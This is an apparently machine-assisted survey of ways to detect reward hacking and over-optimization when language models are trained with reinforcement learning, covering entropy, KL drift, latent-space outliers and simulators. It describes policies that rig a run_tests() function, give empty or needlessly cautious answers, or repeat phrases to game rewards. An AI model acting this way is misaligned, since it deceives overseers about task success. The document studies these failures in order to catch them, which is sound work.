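A developer doesn't have to guess the phrase in advance. A program can count every three-word phrase in the policy's and the reference model's responses to the same prompts, and list the phrases whose frequency has risen most. A person can read the list in a minute or two. Huang and colleagues mention emojis, markdown formatting and response length as other patterns that policies exploit, and similar counts would cover all of them. The method would miss an exploit with no fixed wording, such as a flattering tone.

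### Falling entropy

Repetition is visible in finished text, while entropy can reveal the narrowing in the probabilities behind it. The entropy at one position is

H = −(sum over all tokens of p × log p)

where p is the policy's probability for each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats. If one of them rises to 99%, the entropy falls to 0.06.

Although entropy can be measured without a reference model, it is closely related to drift. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues point out that a KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus if the reference gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the divergence from that uniform reference is log V − H, where H is the entropy, so the divergence rises as entropy falls. Uniformly random text is undesirable, which is one reason lower entropy is often healthy.

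The collapse rule in *Long-MDR* compares moving averages at the two ends of a window of updates. It reports a collapse if, for several checks in a row, entropy has fallen by at least a set amount while the answer score has changed by no more than another set amount. The answer score is the judge's raw score for the final answer, without the bonuses and penalties for behavior, because changes in those could hide a plateau.

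When the rule detected a collapse, the program returned to the checkpoint from step 20, increased the reward for entropy and lowered the learning rate. Entropy then recovered, KL grew more slowly than in the original run, and validation performance improved. This is encouraging, but it is one recovery in one run, and the problem was stalled exploration rather than reward hacking. After the recovery, the model scored 42.3% on validation with a limit of 75 tool-use turns and 35.7% with a limit of 50, so some of the improvement over earlier checkpoints may come from a longer limit.

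### Low entropy before reinforcement learning begins

Sometimes the policy is already too narrow before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained five of the checkpoints with the same GRPO reinforcement learning setup, which rewarded a program only if it passed all its tests. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

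Before reinforcement learning, more passes raised the model's pass@1, the chance that one sampled program is correct, from 0.151 to 0.187. But average entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats, and results after reinforcement learning got worse. The best pass@10 during training, the chance that at least one of ten programs is correct, fell from 0.806 for the checkpoint with the fewest passes to 0.481 for the one with the most.

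The explanation is that GRPO, as noted earlier, reinforces nothing when every response in a group earns the same reward. If a program has probability p of being correct, the chance of this in a group of eight independent samples is

(1 − p)^8 + p^8

About 19% of groups are wasted at p = 0.187, and half are wasted at p = 0.083. The most heavily trained checkpoint fell to p = 0.02 by step 200, and at that value 85% of groups are wasted.

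Aphale and Liu propose two alarms. The first flags a checkpoint with entropy below 0.18 nats before reinforcement learning. The second flags a run whose entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. In the table, the two entropy columns come from one seed, and the peak pass@10 is averaged over three seeds.

| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Fall in entropy by step 150 | Peak pass@10 |
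|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | 0.481 |

Both alarms flag the worst checkpoint but miss the second-worst, at 3.8 passes, and the first also flags the checkpoint at 1.9 passes, which did best in a more thorough test after training. Aphale and Liu chose the limits using these same runs. With a larger DeepSeek model, all four checkpoints improved slightly and had average entropies above 0.18, though one average was only 0.185. Aphale and Liu claim only that lower entropy indicates higher risk, not that 0.18 is a universal limit.

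The 0.18 limit is also hard to reuse because Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the position where the response begins and, during training, used the lowest value among five problems. Many training programs instead average entropy over every token, so their entropy charts can't be compared directly with the limit.

The first alarm is early because it requires no reinforcement learning. The second came after performance had started to decline in the run from the most heavily trained checkpoint. In that run, pass@10 peaked at step 50 and had fallen by two-thirds by step 200, and the alarm came at step 150. Stopping then could still save most of the compute in a 400-step run.

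KL divergence could not have replaced the first alarm, because it starts at zero when the heavily trained checkpoint is also the reference model, even though both copies are too narrow. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the peak pass@10 of the most heavily trained checkpoint from 0.527 to 0.461, although Aphale and Liu tried only one coefficient and one seed.

Aphale and Liu raised the entropy artificially with label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every token in the vocabulary. The checkpoint's pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose to 0.600, but its peak pass@10 afterwards was only 0.214, the lowest in the study. Label smoothing had given extra probability to tokens regardless of whether they could lead to a correct program. A checkpoint can therefore have enough entropy to avoid triggering a warning and still be a bad starting point.

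The tests were a reasonable measure of the task, and the failing policies passed them less often, so none of this was reward hacking. A developer would have seen the problem on the ordinary reward chart, so the benefit of measuring entropy was knowing which checkpoints to avoid.

### Sudden growth in entropy patterns

Entropy can also become more varied when a policy breaks down. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) trained four models on mathematics problems with rewards that ignored whether the answer was right. One reward penalized the length of a response and the other its total entropy. Neither setup used a KL penalty.

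The rewards helped at first. The models had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and many responses reached it before giving an answer. With the length penalty, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on a set of competition problems rose from 1.25% to 42.9% as its average response shrank from 4,092 tokens to 3,073. Further training erased the gains. In a variant of this run, accuracy fell from 38.75% at step 165 to zero at step 180.

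This case is closer to over-optimization than the coding study. Shorter responses were a useful proxy for finishing in time, but an empty response would earn the highest reward. The policy kept improving on its training measure after that measure had stopped helping with the task. It didn't need to find a hidden flaw, though, because the rewards never depended on correct answers.

To describe the collapse, Zhang and colleagues recorded the entropy of each token in the models' responses every five training steps. They then sorted the tokens into two or three groups by how their entropy changed over the run. With three groups, the lowest-entropy group contained more arithmetic and formatting, and the highest contained more words expressing uncertainty and planning. They plotted each response in two or three dimensions, using its average entropy in each group as a coordinate. They then drew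 the smallest convex shape around all the points so far and measured how quickly it grew.

The shape grew suddenly around the time of the collapse. When it was growing fastest, a median of 47% of responses lay outside the previous shape, so the growth did not come from just a few odd responses. The timing changed little when Zhang and colleagues removed the most extreme responses or used only half the sample. The shape grew more slowly in comparison runs that rewarded correct answers.

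The growth coincided with the sharp fall in accuracy in most runs and came afterwards in the others, so it gave no advance warning. Checks every five steps could have missed a lead of one or two steps, but a lead that short would leave little time to act.

The method would also need changes before anyone could use it during training, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the tokens using the whole run, including checkpoints from after the collapse. A live version would have to use groups from an earlier run, and the researchers caution that the sizes of these shapes are not directly comparable between models.

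## Measuring drift inside the network

KL divergence, perplexity and entropy all depend on token probabilities, as do detectors that compare the probabilities of an agent's actions. These measures can't distinguish a change of wording from a change of substance. Suppose the reference model writes "big" and "large" equally often, while the policy always writes "large". Each use adds 0.69 nats, so a response with ten of them has drifted by 6.9 nats without becoming better or worse. The needless apologies in the earlier example added only 1.7 nats.

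Some researchers measure drift by comparing hidden representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from a text before producing its output. In a network trained to predict quality, replacing "big" with "large" should barely change a response's representation, while adding a needless apology should change it more. This measure could stay low when changes are harmless and rise when they affect the reward. Whether it does depends on which network is used and what it has learned.

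### A reward model with a bottleneck

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward model designed to keep only the information it needs to predict human preferences. The main goal was a better reward, but the model's latent space also provided a way to measure drift.

An ordinary reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs a score. InfoRM first compresses the prompt and response into a short list of coordinates, 128 by default, and computes the score from those alone. For each coordinate, it outputs a mean and a spread, then draws a random value from the bell curve they define. Training maximizes

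log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) − β × ( KL(chosen) + KL(rejected) )

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into the probability that people prefer the chosen response. The KL terms measure how far each response's bell curves are from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1, not how far the policy is from the reference model. They penalize information about the text. A coordinate that always follows the standard curve carries no such information and adds no penalty. One with mean 1 and spread 1 has a KL of 0.5 nats, which adds 0.05 to the penalty when β is 0.1, so it is worth keeping only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

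In a simulation with a gold reward model, the policy trained on an ordinary reward model became over-optimized as its KL divergence grew. The KL divergence of the policy trained on InfoRM also grew, but that policy kept improving, even when 25% of the preference labels were wrong.

To detect over-optimization, Miao and colleagues compared the policy's responses with the reference model's in InfoRM's space. Their cluster separation index groups the policy's responses into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest reference response:

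index = sum over clusters of (number of responses × distance)

Suppose 90 of 100 responses form a cluster 0.2 units from the nearest reference response, and the other 10 form a cluster 5 units away. The index is (90 × 0.2) + (10 × 5) = 68, and 50 of that comes from the 10 unusual responses. The total also depends on the number of responses and the scale of the space, so a threshold from one setup would not be valid for another.

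In a run with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues call this timely detection, but they checked the jump against outliers in a plot of the same space, not against a measured fall in quality. They acknowledge that the method has some latency and requires running the model on test datasets.

### Calculating the share of outliers

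In October 2025, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, introduced a measure with a statistical threshold. It works as follows:

1. Have the reference model answer a set of prompts, and compute InfoRM's representation of each response. These points form the baseline cloud.
2. Calculate the cloud's mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.
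3. Compute the representation s of each policy response and its squared Mahalanobis distance from the cloud, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
4. Convert d² to a p-value, the chance that a point from the cloud would lie at least that far out. If the cloud follows a multivariate bell curve, d² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate.
5. Count the response as an outlier if its p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.01.

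The severity score is the share of responses that are outliers, which the paper calls the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

In a simplified example, the space has only two coordinates, detail and caution, though real coordinates have no such labels. The reference responses average 0 on both, with a standard deviation of 2 for detail and 0.5 for caution, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance d² is then (detail/2)² + (caution/0.5)², and the p-value in two dimensions is exp(−d²/2).

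| Policy response | Detail | Caution | Ordinary distance | d² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.32 |
| Answer with a caveat | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Long answer with a caveat | 4 | 1 | 4.1 | 8 | 0.02 |
| Needless refusal | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 16 | 0.0003 |

Only the refusal is an outlier at the 0.01 level, so the score is 25%. Two of the other responses are further away than the refusal in ordinary distance, but they differ mainly in how detailed they are, which already varied a lot in the reference model's responses.

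With more coordinates, small shifts add up. For 128 coordinates, d² averages 128 in the baseline cloud, and the 0.01 threshold is about 168. If training moves every coordinate's average by 0.2 standard deviations, about 2% of responses become outliers. The share rises to about a third with a shift of 0.5 and about 96% with a shift of 0.8. A steady drift can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score, even if the shifts are harmless.

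The 0.01 level also doesn't guarantee that only 1% of ordinary responses are flagged. Miao and colleagues remove the most distant points from the cloud so that it fits a bell curve better, which shrinks the cloud and makes other responses look more extreme. They also apply a mapping that makes hacked responses stand out. A developer can check the actual rate by scoring responses from the reference model that weren't used to build the cloud.

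The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect this distance to matter. If the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the developer learned the weights from comparisons of typical reference responses, then the possible error in a response's reward grows in proportion to the response's Mahalanobis distance. But InfoRM computes its reward with a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, and the experiments used Anthropic's preference data rather than comparisons of the reference model's own responses.

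### Tests of the outlier share

Miao and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They took prompts from 15 datasets covering topics such as general instructions, safety and factual questions. GPT-4 labeled a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or largely off topic.

For all four models and all 15 datasets, the hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal ones. In a comparison on one model and dataset, ordinary distance and the angle between representations did not clearly separate the two groups. The choice of reward model also mattered, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's space did not reliably correspond to hacked responses.

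In the runs with an ordinary reward model, the outlier share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Late in training, the policy's win rate against the reference model, as judged by GPT-4, also fell markedly. The paper plots the two measures separately and doesn't report how many steps apart they changed, so the lead time is unknown. It gives no false-positive rate for responses or whole runs.

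The policies in the main experiments were trained on prompts from two Anthropic datasets and tested on prompts from the 15 datasets. The tests show that the distance works on varied prompts, but not that an early warning based on it would work in many different training runs.

The most practical test used the outlier share to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 policy. Stopping early substantially improved the result on two datasets and beat a full run with a KL penalty, which is good evidence that the signal can come early enough to be useful. However, the paper doesn't compare this method with stopping at a chosen KL divergence or a fixed step, which might have worked just as well.

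Miao and colleagues also subtract the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. This improved the win rate in most comparisons, especially on prompts about harmful requests. The outlier share stayed low in these runs, but the penalty itself may have kept it low, as can happen with a KL penalty, so the win rates are better evidence that the method helped.

### Energy loss in the final layer

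Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked inside the policy instead of a reward model. They define a representation's "energy" as its L1 norm, the sum of its numbers' absolute values. The energy loss of a layer is

ΔE = ‖input‖₁ − ‖output‖₁

averaged over the tokens of a response. If a layer receives (3, −2, 1) and outputs (1, −2, 0.5), the energy falls from 6 to 3.5, so the loss is 2.5.

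They trained Llama 3, Llama 2, Mistral and DeepSeek models, again with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on dialogue and summarization. The final layer's energy loss gradually rose during training in every case, and it rose more for hacked responses than for normal ones. Earlier layers showed less consistent patterns.

GPT-4 again labeled the hacked dialogue responses, but it could not reliably identify hacked summaries, so InfoRM labeled those. The summarization result therefore shows that two internal measures agree. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of 200 dialogue responses and with InfoRM on 95% of 200 summaries. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many responses were hacked. If only 5% were, a labeler that called everything normal would also be right 95% of the time.

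Miao and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much a response depends on its prompt. They give it an upper limit:

mutual information ≤ average of (ΔE + α)² / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

In this formula, σ is a positive constant and α is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy. They conclude that higher energy loss lowers the limit while ΔE is below −α, and they leave open what happens above that point. But −α is the average energy loss, so the average of (ΔE + α)² is the variance of the energy loss. If training raised every response's energy loss by the same amount, the limit would not change. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why higher average energy loss should indicate hacking, so the case for the measure depends on the experiments.

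One experiment directly tested how much responses depend on their prompts by comparing each response's perplexity with and without its prompt. For example, if the perplexity is 10 without the prompt and 4 with it, the prompt has reduced it by 60%. The prompt might reduce the perplexity of a generic response by only 10%, because that response would suit almost any prompt. On three models, responses with very high energy loss depended less on their prompts.

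The strongest evidence comes from adding a penalty for the change in energy loss relative to the reference model. With the penalty, far fewer responses showed reward hacking, and the win rate no longer fell late in training. With Llama 3 on one dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy in 51% of comparisons and a policy trained with a KL penalty in 20%. Human judges preferred them in 49% and 19%, respectively.

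Although energy loss works well as a penalty, it may not be a good early warning. It rose throughout ordinary training, including before the win rate fell, and the paper gives no value at which the rise becomes excessive.

### Practical limits of internal measures

Measuring energy loss requires access to the policy's hidden states, but the outlier share can be calculated from only the text of the prompts and responses, because InfoRM computes the representations. An outside evaluator with InfoRM and a set of responses from the reference model could therefore use the outlier share without the policy's weights.

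Finding a suitable reward model is a bigger obstacle. Most RLVR runs have no reward model, so a developer would have to train one just for monitoring. Preference data about helpful conversation may also contain little information about code that passes its tests without solving the task. The experiments covered only dialogue and summarization.

Even with suitable data, the bottleneck filters information by whether it helps predict the preference labels, which is not always the same as whether it matters to people. If raters tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices and may survive the compression. In the 2025 experiments with Llama 2, however, policies trained on InfoRM wrote substantially shorter responses than those trained on an ordinary reward model, so the bottleneck seems to reduce this bias in practice.

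The GPT-4 labels also limit the evidence. They cover repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant text, which are fairly obvious faults that a capable judge could find in the responses without any internal measure. The labeling instructions did not mention flattery or confident false claims, so the tests don't show whether those would also appear as outliers.

Training can also change the representation without changing the model's behavior. Llama models, for example, rescale the final layer's output to a standard size before computing token probabilities. If training halved that output, the energy loss would rise but the probabilities would stay the same.

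InfoRM avoids this problem as long as its weights stay frozen, because a given prompt and response then keep the same representation throughout the run. But if InfoRM also supplies the reward, the policy may learn responses that exploit InfoRM's errors while staying inside the baseline cloud. A separate monitor is safer, especially one trained on different preference data.

Retraining the reward model between rounds creates a new space, so the developer has to rebuild the cloud and can't compare new scores directly with old ones. Retraining may not remove the blind spots either. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often come to share blind spots.

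## Do drift signals appear before the damage?

To test directly whether drift gives early warning, researchers would need to measure drift throughout a run, score true quality independently at the same steps, and repeat this over many good and bad runs. The closest experiments each do only part of this. Several compare separate policies instead of following one policy over time, so they can show that drift accompanies damage but not that drift comes first.

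### Comparing policies with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested distance from a trusted policy as a detector, using small agents in simulations instead of language models. In one simulation, the policy controls a car joining a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy reward is a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the car before it merged. Highway traffic then never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped car stuck.

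In another simulation, the policy sets social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, and the proxy reward ignores the political downside of strict rules. The larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of infection.

True reward sometimes dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating visible trends would miss such a change, so they looked for a detector that could recognize a bad policy without access to its true reward. For each of five tasks, they trained policies of different sizes. One of the researchers labeled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous ones. The detector also had a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable true reward. It worked as follows:

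1. Run the unknown policy in the simulation, 5 times for traffic or 32 times for the epidemic.
2. At regular intervals, take the situation it has reached and compute both policies' action probabilities there.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Use the average distance, or the range of distances, as the policy's anomaly score.

They tried two distances. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two policies from an even mixture of both, so it stays finite even if one policy never takes an action that the other does. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities.

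Each percentage in the table is the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals weighted wrongly | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
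| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the epidemic task, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly worse than guessing, while the range of Hellinger distances did very well. This is probably because a policy that imposes restrictions too early behaves like the trusted one on most days and very differently on a few. Those few days widen the range even when they barely change the average. Averaging KL over every token of a long response could hide a short exploit in the same way.

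The samples are small. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, the score compares only 21 pairs, so a single pair changes it by almost 5 points. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, but so would a detector that flagged every policy. In 5 of the 15 combinations of detector and task, the best F1 score is the same as flagging every policy would give.

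The experiment can't measure lead time because the policies differ in size, not in how long they were trained. The trusted policy is also a separately trained agent rather than an earlier copy of the policy under test. That probably makes detection harder, since two good agents can differ in many harmless ways.

### Trial runs with one reward at a time

Li and colleagues measured drift in language models, but they used it to decide which of several rewards to trust. They combined a reward for correctness with one of four extra rewards that were easier to earn:

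- Brevity: the response to a mathematics problem has fewer than 200 tokens.
- Negative answer: the final answer is below zero, although only about 5% of the correct answers are.
- Speed: a program finishes in less than 60 milliseconds.
- Instant exit: a program finishes in less than 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the study does.

Adding an extra reward with the same weight as correctness did severe damage. Qwen3-4B trained on correctness alone solved 63.4% of held-out mathematics problems within four attempts. With the brevity reward added, it solved 22.0%, and its responses averaged nine tokens. With the negative-answer reward added instead, it solved 4.1%, and nearly all its answers were negative.

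Li and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, without a KL penalty, to find out in advance which reward to trust. They then had each copy answer 256 held-out prompts and calculated its per-token reverse KL from the starting model. Each trial used about 7.5% as much sampling as a main run.

The middle columns of the table give the reverse KL in nats per token. The last two show how many times further the model drifted with the extra reward than with correctness.

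| Model and extra reward | Extra reward alone | Correctness alone | Ratio, reverse KL | Ratio, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, speed | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instant exit | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
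| Qwen3-4B, speed | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instant exit | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

In all eight comparisons, the extra reward moved the model further from the reference than correctness did, by 2.8 to 23.4 times, so trusting the reward with the lowest reverse KL always meant trusting correctness. Li and colleagues then gave the extra reward only for correct responses. With this change, Qwen3-4B trained with the brevity reward solved 58.1% of the problems, and its responses were 44% shorter than with correctness alone.

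This is good evidence that drift can rank rewards, but not that it can warn of over-optimization within a single run. Li and colleagues compared separate trial runs after 300 steps, so their comparison can't show whether drift rose before or after the model stopped solving problems. A developer with one run and one reward also has no other run's drift to compare with.

An absolute limit on drift would have failed here. Training Qwen3-4B on correctness in mathematics produced 1.01 nats per token, more than either exploitable programming reward did, so a limit low enough to catch the programming exploits would have raised a false alarm in that healthy run. The two correctness runs for Qwen3-4B in mathematics also differ by almost a factor of two, at 1.01 and 0.52. The 1.46 for negative answers was paired with the second run, which gave a ratio of 2.8. Pairing it with the first would have given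 1.4.

The brevity results also depend on dividing divergence by response length. A nine-token response at 4.18 nats per token has a total divergence of about 38 nats, while a 300-token response at 1.01 nats per token has about 300. Li and colleagues reasonably chose the per-token figure so that they could compare runs with very different response lengths, but ranking the rewards by total divergence could have made brevity look safer.

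In the combined runs, the success rate on the extra reward rose before correctness fell. A developer who has separate rewards can plot each one to see this simpler early signal without measuring drift. The main benefit of the drift comparison is therefore that it comes before the combined run begins.

### Why forward KL did worse

Forward KL separated the rewards less well in programming and failed to separate them in mathematics. For Qwen3-4B the order reversed, with a forward KL of 0.15 nats per token for the brevity reward and 0.68 for the correctness reward.

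Li and colleagues explain the difference with two bell curves. The first, centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, represents the starting model. The trained model keeps 95% of its probability on that curve and moves 5% to a second curve of the same width centered at 6. The second curve represents an invented behavior that the starting model almost never shows.

Forward KL averages the log-ratio over the starting model's samples, which almost never land near 6. At an ordinary sample, the trained model's probability is 95% of the starting model's, so the forward KL is about log(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats.

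Reverse KL averages over the trained model's samples, and 5% of those come from the new curve. Their average log-ratio is

log 0.05 + 6²/2 = −3 + 18 = 15

The 5% of samples with the new behavior contribute 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 nats. The other 95% contribute 0.95 × log 0.95, or −0.05, so the reverse KL is 0.70 nats. If the new behavior were twice as far away, at 12, the reverse KL would rise to about 3.4 nats and the forward KL would stay at 0.05.

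Forward KL is more sensitive to the opposite change. When the starting model had two separate behaviors and the trained model kept only one, Li and colleagues calculated a forward KL of 8.31 nats and a reverse KL of 0.69. They therefore recommend forward KL for detecting forgetting and reverse KL for detecting invention.

The example probably explains only part of the mathematics result. The starting Qwen3-4B model's responses averaged 497 tokens, so 0.15 nats per token is about 75 nats per response, far more than the small constant in the example. The location of the changes is likely another cause. A model that has learned to answer immediately differs from the starting model mostly in its first tokens, and dividing by the length of the starting model's long responses makes that difference look small. Training for correctness may change many steps of the reasoning.

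### A spike in image generation

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tracked drift over time, although in an image model. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo using four reward models. CLIP and ICT score how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS and HP predict which images people prefer.

To test whether simple statistics could reveal reward hacking, one paper measured 50 images for the same prompt every 100 steps. Human experts judged that hacking began at step 200 and attributed it to the HPS reward, which typically causes damage such as over-saturated colors and vertical stripes. The table shows the KL divergence from a reference distribution, which the paper lists separately for each reward.

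| Reward | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 5.96 | 13.88 | 5.90 | 8.01 | 9.63 |
| CLIP | 5.54 | 19.42 | 4.98 | 13.18 | 18.06 |
| HPS | 9.19 | 19.98 | 5.33 | 13.09 | 19.60 |
| HP | 4.81 | 14.19 | 6.22 | 11.05 | 11.33 |

All four figures more than doubled at step 200, so the spike revealed the problem but not which reward caused it. The separate figures suggest that Ba and colleagues compared distributions of reward scores, so one large change in the images could shift all four at once.

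The spike gave no measurable advance warning. It first appeared at the same check as the hacking, and the checks were 100 steps apart, so either could have started first. The spike was also brief. By step 300, three of the four figures were below their step-100 values, so a developer who compared only those two checks would have seen little sign of a problem.

The result comes from a single prompt. The diagnosis is also slightly puzzling, because the average HPS score fell at every check after step 100, although a policy that exploits a reward normally raises it. KL varied widely between prompts, ranging from about 5 to more than 19 across three prompts at step 300. Ba and colleagues consider this a reason to reject such statistics, since each training step uses different prompts, but a developer can avoid the problem by measuring drift on a fixed set of prompts.

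Ba and colleagues instead used a vision-language model to compare new images with examples of the damage each reward tends to cause. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. At step 200 of training, it identified HPS as the problem, and the program removed that reward and returned to the checkpoint from step 100. The program removed CLIP at step 600. This method can identify the reward responsible because they had already collected examples of each kind of damage, so it might miss a new kind.

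### A practitioner's failure catalog

Verma describes a warning that comes 30 to 100 steps before a break in the reward chart. One run in the book would have shown no such break, because the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Two entries in the book's failure catalog come closer to linking drift with true quality. In "reference drift", the reward rises steadily and the KL divergence from the reference model climbs without limit while a held-out score falls, typically over steps 100 to 300. Verma blames a weak KL penalty and recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001. In "repetition hacking", the text degrades into nonsense or loops, and the divergence again rises while quality falls, usually over steps 50 to 150. The cause is a reward for surface features, such as length or keywords, combined with a weak penalty, and Verma recommends a coefficient of at least 0.005.

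Neither entry gives separate dates for the two changes, so the lead time could be dozens of steps or zero. "Reference drift" is defined partly by high divergence, so it can't be used to test how often divergence catches bad runs. A catalog of failures also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because it contains no healthy runs.

The book draws on Verma's own experiments, and such experience helps in choosing what to plot. But the two entries don't name the runs behind their step ranges, so a reader can't tell whether a range summarizes many runs or only a couple. The estimated lead time could also easily be wrong if a developer used a small evaluation to date the fall in quality. When Verma enlarged one evaluation from 36 samples to 500, the ranking changed.

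Verma's practical advice relies less on drift than the timing claim might suggest. In the book's troubleshooting guide, Verma recommends that when the reward is rising and held-out scores are falling, the first step should be to check the parts of the reward and audit the model's behavior. For repetition hacking, Verma writes that only a separate held-out judge reveals the problem. For a policy that pads its answers, the sign is response length that keeps climbing after correctness levels off, typically over steps 100 to 200.

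### Forecasting hacking without measuring drift

*SimHack* has the most precise timing results of these studies, but it doesn't use drift. Its main experiments use coding problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt names a function, `run_tests()`, that will evaluate the model's program, but doesn't include the function's code, so the model can write its own version that accepts a wrong solution. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack.

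For each training problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each step, it draws responses from these probabilities, then adjusts them according to which behaviors earned more reward than their group's average. A hack on one problem can also make hacks on other problems more likely. The researchers estimate the size of these effects from real reference runs.

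The full dataset has 325 runs, but the main test fitted the simulator to only 10, all using the same recipe and a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The simulator then forecast the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the researchers compared the forecasts with 10 real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

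These results are better than they may sound because onset varies widely between repeated runs. Even when the researchers used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of the other five, the average error was 23.5% and the correlation was 0.67.

Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, which lowers their average errors. That recipe used a lower learning rate, and the errors were probably zero because its runs never reached the onset. The researchers record the onset of such runs as the final step, which is easy to predict. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

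A forecast made before training leaves more time to act than any alarm during a run. When the researchers used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. The 10 reference runs took about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model, so the method is worthwhile when a developer wants to compare several recipes.

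But the simulator needs reference runs on the same problems and a program that can recognize the hack, so it can only forecast known exploits. Measuring drift requires neither, which is its main advantage. Variation between runs is a problem for both approaches. If an alarm came 40 steps early in one run, that would be only weak evidence of a similar lead in the next, even with the same recipe.

### Collapse and competent cheating

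Most of the evidence for drift as a warning sign comes from collapse, where the output loses its ordinary form. Li and colleagues' policies ended up producing nine-token guesses, constant negative answers and programs that exited immediately. Ba and colleagues' images became visibly distorted, and the text in Verma's repetition entry turned into loops. Drift detects such changes fairly well, but a person can also detect them by reading a few responses.

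In competent cheating, the policy exploits a flaw in the reward while its output stays well formed. The responses in *SimHack* are an example, since a program with its own run_tests() function can look like ordinary code. *SimHack* counts a response as a hack if it contains a rigged test function, even when its solution is correct, so the cheating can spread before the share of correct programs falls. A warning before that fall would be especially valuable, but *SimHack* reports no drift readings, so it can't show whether drift would have provided one.

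The stopped car in Pan and colleagues' simulation is the closest of these tests to competent cheating, because the larger agents controlled traffic skillfully in pursuit of the wrong goal. On that task, the two detectors that averaged distances scored 52.7% and 55.4%, barely better than guessing, while the detector that used the range of distances scored 71.4%. Simulated traffic is very different from language, so this is only weak evidence that average drift misses competent cheating.

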